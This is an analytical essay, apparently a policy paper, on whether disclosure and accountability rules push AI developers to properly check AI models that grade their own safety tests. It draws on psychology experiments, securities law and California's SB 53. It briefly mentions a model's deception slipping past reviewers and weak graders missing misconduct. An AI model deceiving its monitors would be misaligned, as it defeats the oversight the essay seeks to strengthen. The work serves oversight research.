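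The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48, according to Cain's dissertation, which has the same title. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. When the conflict was disclosed, estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, which did not make up for the extra $4. With disclosure, their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, while the advisers' rose from $1.50 to $1.86. Both changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

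Students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second study in the dissertation avoided this problem by asking 261 people about four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000 on average, while those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,000. Later work has confirmed the advisers' exaggeration more clearly than the harm to the people they advised.

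*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, for two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. A release committee might similarly decide that reading 20 transcripts is enough, because it will disclose that an AI model graded the rest. Nobody has run this experiment on AI developers, whose committees include people who can object.

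### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

The result can reverse if advisers can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked people to estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse, raising the average overestimate from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted pay, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, the share choosing conflicted pay fell from 39% to 16%.

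Today a developer can usually avoid relying on an untested grader. As the volume of test results grows, it may lose that choice, and disclosure could then start to work as it did for the advisers who could not refuse a conflict. It also matters when the developer learns that it will have to disclose. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, notes that advisers are more likely to turn down a conflict if they know about the requirement when deciding whether to accept. For an AI developer, that decision comes when an engineer sets up the grading, possibly months before anyone drafts the report.

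The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. In Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), disclosure tended to make volunteers more biased when they played financial advisers, a role in which they thought self-interest was normal. Disclosure typically made real financial and medical advisers less biased, because it reminded them to put clients first. AI safety staff may have similar norms, but the profession is young, and the people who approve a release are also responsible for its commercial success.

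Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging experimental results generalize well to professional life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor's bias is often unintentional. Their objection applies strongly to premature reliance, because a developer that sincerely trusts its AI grader doesn't see a conflict of interest that it should avoid.

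Disclosure may also make readers trust the developer more. In an experiment that Sah describes, about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon who recommended treatment for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74% chose it, compared with 65% when he did not. The admission made him seem more expert. A customer might likewise read "our model helped to evaluate itself" as evidence that the developer is technically advanced. Sah recommends that a third party make the disclosure, since people feel less pressure to follow the advice when they learn of the conflict from someone else.

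### Warnings, consent and cautious forecasts

A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks it describes. She generally can't sue just because one of them occurs, though she can still sue a careless surgeon. A warning label on a ladder gives its manufacturer a similar defence against a buyer who ignores it. In both cases, the warning moves some responsibility to the recipient, who could have declined the operation or not bought the ladder.

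The people most at risk from an AI model may have had no warning and no chance to refuse the risk. Ortutay quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Investors who read this can decide not to buy the shares, but a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack by an AI system has had no such choice. Consent generally binds only the person who gives it, so the developer could not easily use other people's consent against the patient. It might have more success blaming someone who did read the disclosure, such as the hospital's software supplier or an official who raised no objection. The patient would then face several organisations, each arguing that another was responsible.

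American securities law protects cautious wording more directly. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* protects listed companies from investors' suits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company is protected if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could cause a different result. Even without good warnings, it is protected unless investors prove that an executive knew the forecast was false or misleading. Either protection is enough, and most courts allow good warnings to protect even a forecast that the company knew was false.

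Ignorance can protect a company in court, as it did when investors sued American Express. The company had warned of a "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector", which the court thought too vague to be meaningful, according to Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA*. The company still won because the investors had not alleged enough facts to show that it knew its forecast was false. Under a similar rule for AI safety, a developer that had never tested its grader would be hard to sue, since it would not know how often the grader was wrong. California's ban on misleading statements already has a good-faith exception.

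But the protection for forecasts would do little for the developer's statement that "our model helped to evaluate itself." It covers claims by investors, not claims by people a model injures, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, such as Anthropic's October filing. It also covers only forecasts and plans, and the developer's statement describes something that has already happened.

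"We judge the risk acceptable" is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a company's registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. If the developer put this opinion in a prospectus without mentioning the model's role, investors might have a claim. Mentioning that role would weaken their claim without improving the evaluation.

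A disclosure can also increase a developer's liability. A developer that writes "we have not tested this grader" admits that it knew about the gap, and a jury may think worse of it for going ahead. Vague wording such as "our model helped" is safer, because it discloses the AI's involvement but not how much the AI did or what nobody checked.

### Compliance on paper

A company can also protect itself by pointing to its procedures. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist, studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but gave little detail on how to prevent it. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers came to regard as what the law required. Employers cited these measures in court, and judges gradually accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.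 Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations a law regulates end up determining what it means.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over that period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the ruling depended on something about the employer that judges could not observe. Edelman objected that courts treated good and bad grievance procedures alike, but she did not argue that all such procedures were empty.

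Judges and regulators would find it just as hard to tell how good an AI grader is, and they have no established standard for adequate checking. They are therefore likely to rely on the frameworks that developers write for themselves, as Illinois's auditors must when they check whether a developer has followed its own framework. If every framework allows a model to grade safety tests and every report mentions it, a court may treat the practice as reasonable care simply because it is common.

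Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to trace how developers arrive at words like "acceptable". Typically, the developer condenses its test results into a summary or a score, measures this against its own framework and presents the release as acceptable once safeguards are in place. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model probably posed a high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to a level it considered acceptable. Samadi credits Meta with separating the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, but points out that readers then need to know how well Meta tested the safeguards. He also warns that a very thorough document can make readers confident before they understand its limits.

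The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows how badly a thorough safety document can fail. The patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

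Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the deaths. For decades, the design had allowed fuel to leak onto a very hot air duct. But the people preparing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet presented the task to the ministry as finished. Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ stopped it.

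Anyone who read the hazard records could have seen that the work was incomplete, but an open hazard did not ground the Nimrod. A developer's risk report could similarly list an untested grader as an open item from one release to the next. If earlier models that an AI system helped to evaluate have caused no disaster, developers can also assume that the next one is "safe anyway." They have less excuse for this assumption, because their record is much shorter than the Nimrod's and each new model differs from the last.

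### Transparency washing

Some scholars fear *transparency washing*, in which disclosure rules let companies and governments look active without changing anything. Bommasani and colleagues concede in their report for California that transparency alone neither repairs harm nor prevents more of it. But they argue that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, campaigners and researchers can work from the same information and judge it against clear standards. They also want a concrete plan for how people will analyse the disclosures and use them to make decisions.

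Outside reviewers can use what a developer discloses to challenge its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contests a conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by criticizing the staff survey that partly supported it. METR could do this because Anthropic had described the survey. Such challenges are harder under California's law, which keeps the quarterly summaries confidential and sets no standard for checking an AI grader.

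The California report presents legal protection as a benefit of disclosure. It argues that companies with good safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by publishing those practices and letting outsiders verify them, while companies with suspect practices would remain the most vulnerable. This is sensible if outsiders actually verify the practices. But if a developer gets the same protection for describing an untested grader, it has less reason to test the grader.

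The earlier inequality shows how this could happen. Suppose the sanction, F, is $20 million, mostly in damages, and keep the earlier guesses of a 5% chance that the grader is wrong and a 30% chance that someone traces the error. The expected sanction is $300,000, which is more than the $250,000 cost of human checking, so the developer pays for the checking. Then suppose a reporting duty doubles the chance of tracing the error to 60%, but the disclosure persuades courts to cut the damages by three quarters, so that F falls to $5 million. The expected sanction drops to $150,000. If the report uses standard wording that hardly anyone can act on, the threat of an objection adds only about $16,000. The total is now less than the cost of checking, so the duty has led the developer to stop checking.

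On the earlier guesses, the threat of an objection is worth $720,000 when a named official receives the one-page form two weeks early, and the developer pays for checking regardless of what the courts do. Legal cover is therefore most dangerous when nobody can respond before the release. The developer's sentence would help an official who learned from the same form how many transcripts people had read and could delay the release until they had read more. If the official lacked that information or the power to delay, the sentence would mainly let the developer say later that it had told everyone.

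### Rules that reduce the protection

A legislature could specify that filing a report does not count as evidence of reasonable care and that an official's silence does not count as approval. It could also bar developers from calling a risk "acceptable" unless they name the standard they used and the evidence that the grader meets it. To avoid the Nimrod's problem, it could set a deadline for each known gap, by which the developer would have to close the gap or stop relying on the grader. Under these rules, a developer could still defend itself with evidence that it had checked carefully.

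The drawback is that developers would write more guarded reports. If a report can be used against a developer in court but not in its defense, the developer's lawyers will cut every admission the law doesn't require. Anthropic's prospectus may already show some of this caution. Mowshowitz thought it downplayed the danger from AI "quite a lot", but he attributed this to the company's wish to sound normal, so fear of lawsuits may not be the reason.

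Securities law gives some idea of how much candour might be lost without legal protection. In 1995 Congress protected companies' forecasts, partly to encourage companies to publish more of them. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC observed that companies did not respond with more or better forecasts, perhaps because courts had not yet explained how the protection worked. If protection did little to increase candour there, removing it from AI safety reports might not make them much less candid.

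A later ruling against Baxter, the maker of the infusion pumps, seemed likely to test this. The court refused to dismiss investors' claims before they had seen internal documents that might show whether Baxter had warned of the right risks. Some commentators feared that companies would publish fewer forecasts, according to an article from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The protection survived largely intact, so we can learn little from the ruling about what companies would do without it.

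Legislators could try to preserve candour by treating explanations and facts differently. They could make a developer's account of what might be wrong with its grader inadmissible as proof of fault, but keep the test logs and the number of transcripts that people read available to anyone suing. Injured people would lose some useful evidence, and lawyers would argue about where explanation ends and fact begins. But staff could write frankly about a weakness without creating proof of fault, and the developer could not use their frankness to excuse a sample of 50 transcripts.

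## Whether having to explain a decision makes it more careful

A reporting duty could make a developer more careful even if nobody outside the company read the report, because people who expect to explain a decision may think harder before they make it. In the invented grading case, an employee who had to justify relying on the older model would need to explain why reading 50 transcripts was enough. She might then realise that a clean sample of 50 can't rule out hundreds of missed cases.

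Her discovery would raise q, the developer's own estimate of the chance that the AI judgment is wrong. The earlier inequality included only a sanction for error. Suppose a wrong verdict would also cost the developer $10 million in withdrawn products and lost customers, whether or not anyone traced the cause. A developer that puts q at 1% expects to lose $103,000 by skipping the human check, which is less than the $250,000 the check costs. At 3% the expected loss is $309,000, so the check is worth paying for even if nobody outside the company objects to skipping it.

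### When people criticise their own views

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability. They concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking only when people learn, before they form a judgment, that they will have to answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if they believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice," Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017).

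In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters told some of them that this person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half did so afterwards.

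The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved it, but worried about executing the innocent, scored 3.

| Person to whom participants would answer | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
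| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to explain their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion. If they had already given one, expecting to explain it made their thinking simpler, because they concentrated on defending it. People who knew their audience's politics and wrote down their thoughts first also shifted their opinions towards that audience's.

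All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but those who wrote after giving an opinion still thought defensively. A law that gives developers a year's notice may likewise fail to prevent defensive thinking if their staff still write each explanation after the decision.

The benefit was also modest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking can still lead to a wrong answer. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments that come closer to measuring accuracy. People in those experiments who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when making predictions about other people.

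### Answering for the method or the result

A company can hold its staff responsible for how they reach a decision (*process accountability*) or for how the decision turns out (*outcome accountability*). In the grading case, a company using process accountability would check whether staff had tested the grader and read enough transcripts, while one using outcome accountability would check whether the released model caused harm.

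Most experiments favour process accountability, where people answer for how they made a decision, over outcome accountability, where they answer for its results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability makes people less likely to keep investing in a failing project and better at judging probabilities. One explanation is that people who answer for results become anxious and think more rigidly, while people who answer for their method know how to defend themselves. Outcome accountability did better on some tasks that called for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis.

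Process accountability also suits AI safety because outcomes reveal little. A model may cause no harm for a year even though its developer never tested the grader. Judging by results would reward that developer for luck. But staff can follow a required method without doing the work well. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that process rules can turn into rituals that deflect outside criticism. They also describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady earnings growth.

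Some financial firms combine the two by limiting the risks staff may take and rewarding profits made within those limits. An AI developer could similarly require a minimum amount of human checking and judge its safety team by how many planted examples of misconduct the grader and human reviewers catch together. Outsiders would again have to choose the examples.

### The cockpit experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without adequate checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a computer task that she and her colleagues used to measure it. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched several gauges for dangerous readings.

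Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without the aid missed only 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed something different. They failed to check the aid in these cases even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

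In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that added accountability to this kind of task. Some students expected to answer for their overall performance, others for only one of decision accuracy, speed or steering, and a comparison group for nothing. Only accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. A release team that answers mainly for meeting a date is in much the same position as the students who answered for their speed.

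Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, a law can't order a safety researcher to feel responsible for the form it makes her sign.

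A smaller experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

### People who check current AI systems

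The closest recent test comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal, then gave each student eight suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1. The researchers had arranged for four of the suggestions to be flawed, such as one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down their reasons.

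Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, so they seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad. But accountability can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between how well a forecaster separates real threats from false alarms and how much evidence the forecaster demands before raising an alarm. A safety reviewer who fears blame could overrule the grader more often and be wrong just as frequently.

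They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. Some participants lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. A reviewer who can't recognise a subtle deception in a transcript still won't recognise it when a form asks her to explain her decision. The experiment also can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of slowing down.

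The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are likely at an AI developer, where overturning a grade may mean spending 15 minutes reading a transcript.

Experts working on familiar tasks may need less pressure to be careful than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. The survey suggests many participants in the other studies, such as online workers paid to finish quickly, had little reason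 to review the AI's advice properly. If so, an AI developer's safety staff will probably start out more careful than the students, but they could lose that advantage if they have to review thousands of transcripts before a deadline.

### Why a company may respond differently

In the experiments, the person who makes a judgment also has to explain it. In a company, researchers may run the tests, a committee may approve the release, and lawyers may write the report a week later. The lawyers may think hard about how to defend the decision, but the committee made it, and its members may never expect to have to explain it themselves.

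The company also tends to know what its audience wants. Patil and colleagues point out that people in experiments on process accountability usually don't know which methods their evaluators will approve of, and that this uncertainty may be why they think more broadly. Organisations have accepted procedures, so their staff can follow the usual method even when it is a bad one.

An experiment on people in more realistic roles supports this concern. *Do the Right Thing* tested the staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

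This is a problem for the fixed questions recommended earlier, because a developer soon learns which answers satisfy the regulator. One solution is to keep the questions about facts, such as the size of the human sample, and add an interview on a topic the developer can't predict. An official might ask the signatory about the grader's errors one quarter and about the choice of test conversations the next.

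The official would need to be competent. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) shows that accountability to a poorly informed audience can make decisions worse, because the audience may reward bad decisions over good ones. An official more impressed by 2,000 skimmed transcripts than by a careful test of the grader would encourage developers to skim.

Fixed release dates make reconsideration harder. The direct evidence on time pressure is unclear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, suggests that its effect may depend on the task. But a date the company has announced is also a commitment, and in the 1989 experiment commitment led people to defend their views instead of criticising them. In an older study by Fox and Staw that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when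 their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A safety manager who has promised the board an October release might react the same way.

Developers control many of these conditions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that motivation and the organisation of work contribute to automation bias, as does the design of the software. European law makes the company that supplies an AI system responsible for helping users be aware of the bias, but the company that uses the system controls their working conditions. A developer that has its own model grade its tests is both supplier and user, so it can change the grader's display, the reviewers' workload and the release date.

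### Two timelines for the invented case

Suppose the developer writes its report after the release decision, when the communications team asks the engineer how the review worked. Now suppose the law instead requires a named safety manager to explain in a signed statement, before the committee meets, why the evidence is sufficient. She must write her first draft before she sees the grader's verdict.

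| Step | Report written after the decision | Signed statement required before it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer sets up the grading | q probably stays the same, because someone else will explain the method much later | q could rise if the engineer expects the manager's questions and tests the grader |
| Staff read 50 transcripts | q stays the same unless somebody asks whether 50 is enough | q is most likely to rise here, because the manager has to defend the number before she knows the verdict |
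| Committee decides | q could rise if members expect to answer questions themselves, but they see only one line | q could rise because members see the sample size and the manager's doubts |
| Company writes the public report | The writer may find the weakness, but has a reason to defend the decision | Little changes, because the report copies the signed statement |
| Developer plans its next release | q could rise if the writer's discovery reaches the engineers | q could rise if later tests prove the manager wrong |

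The second timeline gives the developer more chances to change its mind while doing so still costs little. The deadline for the statement matters as much as its place in the sequence. Ten people need about six weeks to read all 10,000 transcripts. If they can start while other work continues, the check costs $250,000 and is worthwhile once q passes about 2.4%. If the manager signs two days before an announced release, the same check would delay the release by six weeks. If that delay cost an extra $1.5 million, q would have to reach 17% before the developer would wait.

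So the manager should start drafting her explanation when the engineer plans the grading, and finish it at least six weeks before the release date becomes public. If the company has already promised customers a date, it has in effect made the decision before she signs, even if the formal decision comes later. She will then probably write the same defence that the communications team would have written.

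Having to sign her name may also make her more careful. Tetlock and colleagues had their accountable participants sign their names to increase their sense of personal responsibility, but did not test the effect of signing separately. Requiring a signature could backfire if the company chose a signatory who rarely objected, or if she felt that admitting to a cursory check excused it.

### Telling reconsideration from better writing

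A balanced, detailed explanation is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered the decision. Lawyers can add objections and replies to a decision that nobody intends to change, and a language model can do it in seconds. The complexity score from the 1989 experiment would then measure the skill of the lawyer or the model. A recorded objection is little better evidence, since Anthropic published a risk report despite Claude's criticisms of it.

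Dated logs are more useful because they could show that staff read another 1,000 transcripts after the manager's first draft, or that the committee postponed a release it had been ready to approve. If 40 statements in a row led to no change, that would suggest the process was a formality, though engineers might have started checking more thoroughly in advance because they knew the manager would ask. An investigator would also need to compare the amount of checking before and after the disclosure duty took effect, allowing for any change in the number of tests.

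The manager could also record her estimate of q before and after writing the statement. A rise from 1% to 4% would show that writing changed her mind, but not that 4% is closer to the truth. If the estimate stays the same, she may have been right from the start or may not have thought about it.

A developer could settle much of this with an experiment. It could plant serious grading errors in half of 200 batches of graded transcripts. Reviewers would write their explanations before deciding whether to approve 100 randomly chosen batches, and after deciding on the other 100. If writing first improves judgment, reviewers should reject more of the faulty batches without rejecting more of the sound ones. They will approve the same faulty batches with more persuasive explanations if writing first improves only the writing.

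## What accountability afterwards can deter

A report that changes nothing before a release can still be useful later, because it shows what the developer claimed and when. On one view, mandated disclosure is valuable mostly because it creates this record. After an accident, an investigator who finds the line "staff read 50 of 10,000 transcripts" in a dated filing doesn't have to reconstruct the review from old emails. A court can compare the line with what the developer told its customers, and an employee can compare it with what she saw. Lawmakers with several such filings can tell whether thin checking was limited to one company or common across the industry.

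A developer that expects to face investigators and courts may also check more carefully. In the inequality, that expectation is the term q · d · F, where q is the chance of a wrong verdict, d is the chance that someone traces the error, and F is the sanction.

### When the threat of paying is enough

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions but makes it pay for any harm it causes, while regulation sets the precautions in advance. Liability works well when companies know more than regulators about their risks, and it costs the state little unless somebody is hurt. It deters poorly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims can't trace the cause or are unlikely to sue.

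A simplified version of his argument fits in one line. A company with assets A, which could cause harm H and has a chance s of having to pay for it, behaves as if the harm were

$$s \cdot \min(H, A)$$

Suppose a safety check costs $30 million and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The check is worth $100 million to society on average, so the developer ought to run it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A developer that could lose only that much would value the check at about $14.7 million. If it also expected only a 30% chance of having to pay, that value would fall to $4.4 million. Both values are below the check's $30 million cost, so the developer would skip it in either case.

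Leading developers can afford to pay damages for smaller accidents. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so $146.6 billion would cover about 11,000 deaths, and a pandemic could kill far more people. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, so after a disaster its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left. A start-up with an equally dangerous model would run out of money much sooner.

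Tracing an error in an AI safety judgment is harder than paying for the harm it causes. A victim would have to show that the model caused the harm, that the test transcripts contained signs of the danger, that the grader missed them, and that people would have caught them in time. If a victim had an independent 70% chance of proving each point, the chance of proving all four would be 24%. Disclosure helps most here, because the victim can use the developer's own report to show who graded the tests and how little of the transcripts people read. Experts would also need the transcripts themselves. In the text that AGORA reproduces, California's law requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from a published document, but it has no similar rule for test transcripts they never meant to publish.

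Some victims won't sue. If a model exposes a little confidential data from each of a million businesses, each business may lose less than a lawyer would cost, and many will never find out. When a developer relies on AI safety judgments too early and no harm results, there is no victim to complain.

Liability usually has the advantage of relying on the developer, which knows more about its systems than a regulator does. That advantage is also weaker here, because neither knows how often an untested grader is wrong. The developer could find out more easily than the regulator, and fear of liability might push it to do so, unless courts accept ignorance as a defence.

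The theory is weakest for irreversible harm. The prospect of paying damages can still deter a developer that expects to survive the accident and be sued. But if a disaster would destroy the company, nobody could collect damages from it, so it has no reason to fear being sued. On Shavell's reasoning, such risks call for rules that apply before release. He thought that liability and regulation often work best together.

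### What California can punish

Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. The developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Relying on an untested grader is not a violation in itself, and neither is releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

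The ban on false statements covers anything materially false or misleading that a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely trusted its grader would meet the first condition. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to announce "no serious misconduct found" after reading 50 transcripts, and a record of the sample size would be strong evidence that it wasn't.

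Amendments in September 2025 weakened the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a scale of penalties for different violations, added the good-faith exception and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry had lobbied for a weaker law. Business groups still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A court can set a smaller penalty, and although the objection is fair for a late form, it has little force against punishing a false statement about safety.

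The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to the public, its developer could have owed up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

Senate Bill 53 also bars developers from stopping staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and from punishing them for doing so. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence,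 that it would have treated her the same way if she hadn't made the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The 2025 amendments removed contractors from these protections, which leaves out external testers and auditors. Winshell (2025) adds in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes weakened safeguards critics had sought. In the invented case, the act might well protect the engineer who set up the grading, but not a contractor who read the 50 transcripts.

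No penalty under Senate Bill 53 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. When California sued OpenAI in November, it cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on the first page of its complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and it can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost it far more than a fine, and would also apply to its next model.

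### Why a false prospectus is more expensive

A developer that sells shares to the public faces a much harsher rule. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was materially misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew, and good faith is no defense. Damages depend on how far the shares fall. If a developer sold $30 billion of shares and the price fell 10% below the offer price when a misleading safety claim came to light, it could owe $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation. It would owe less if it could prove that something else caused part of the fall.

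This liability affects behaviour before anyone sues. Investors can sue over the text as it stood when the registration took effect, so a company can correct its drafts before then. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was still a draft when the company filed it on 2 November. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated carefully, so they have good reason to question each claim beforehand.

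A claim about an AI grader is more likely to appear in a system card, where a listed company has more protection because investors who sue over a misleading statement must prove that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. Senate Bill 53 doesn't count falls in share value as damage, while the securities rules compensate investors for little else. A hospital patient hurt by an AI model can't collect compensation under either law.

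### A million dollars against a week's delay

Human checking cost $250,000 in the earlier examples, but a delayed release could cost a developer far more. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% of revenue, or about $196 million a week. Customers could keep using existing models while a new one was delayed, so a week's delay would probably cost less than that.

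The table shows how large the sanction (F) or the loss from an objection (B) would have to be to make a one-week delay worthwhile. Each column assumes the other threat is zero. The calculations use the earlier guesses of a 5% chance of error and a 30% chance that someone traces it. For B, they assume that a named official receives a one-page form two weeks early (r = 0.8 and a = 45%).

| What a week's delay costs | C | F needed | B needed |
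|---|---|---|---|
| All of a week's revenue | $1.3 billion | $87 billion | $3.6 billion |
| The adjusted profit on that revenue | $196 million | $13 billion | $545 million |
| The adjusted profit on a tenth of it | $20 million | $1.3 billion | $54 million |

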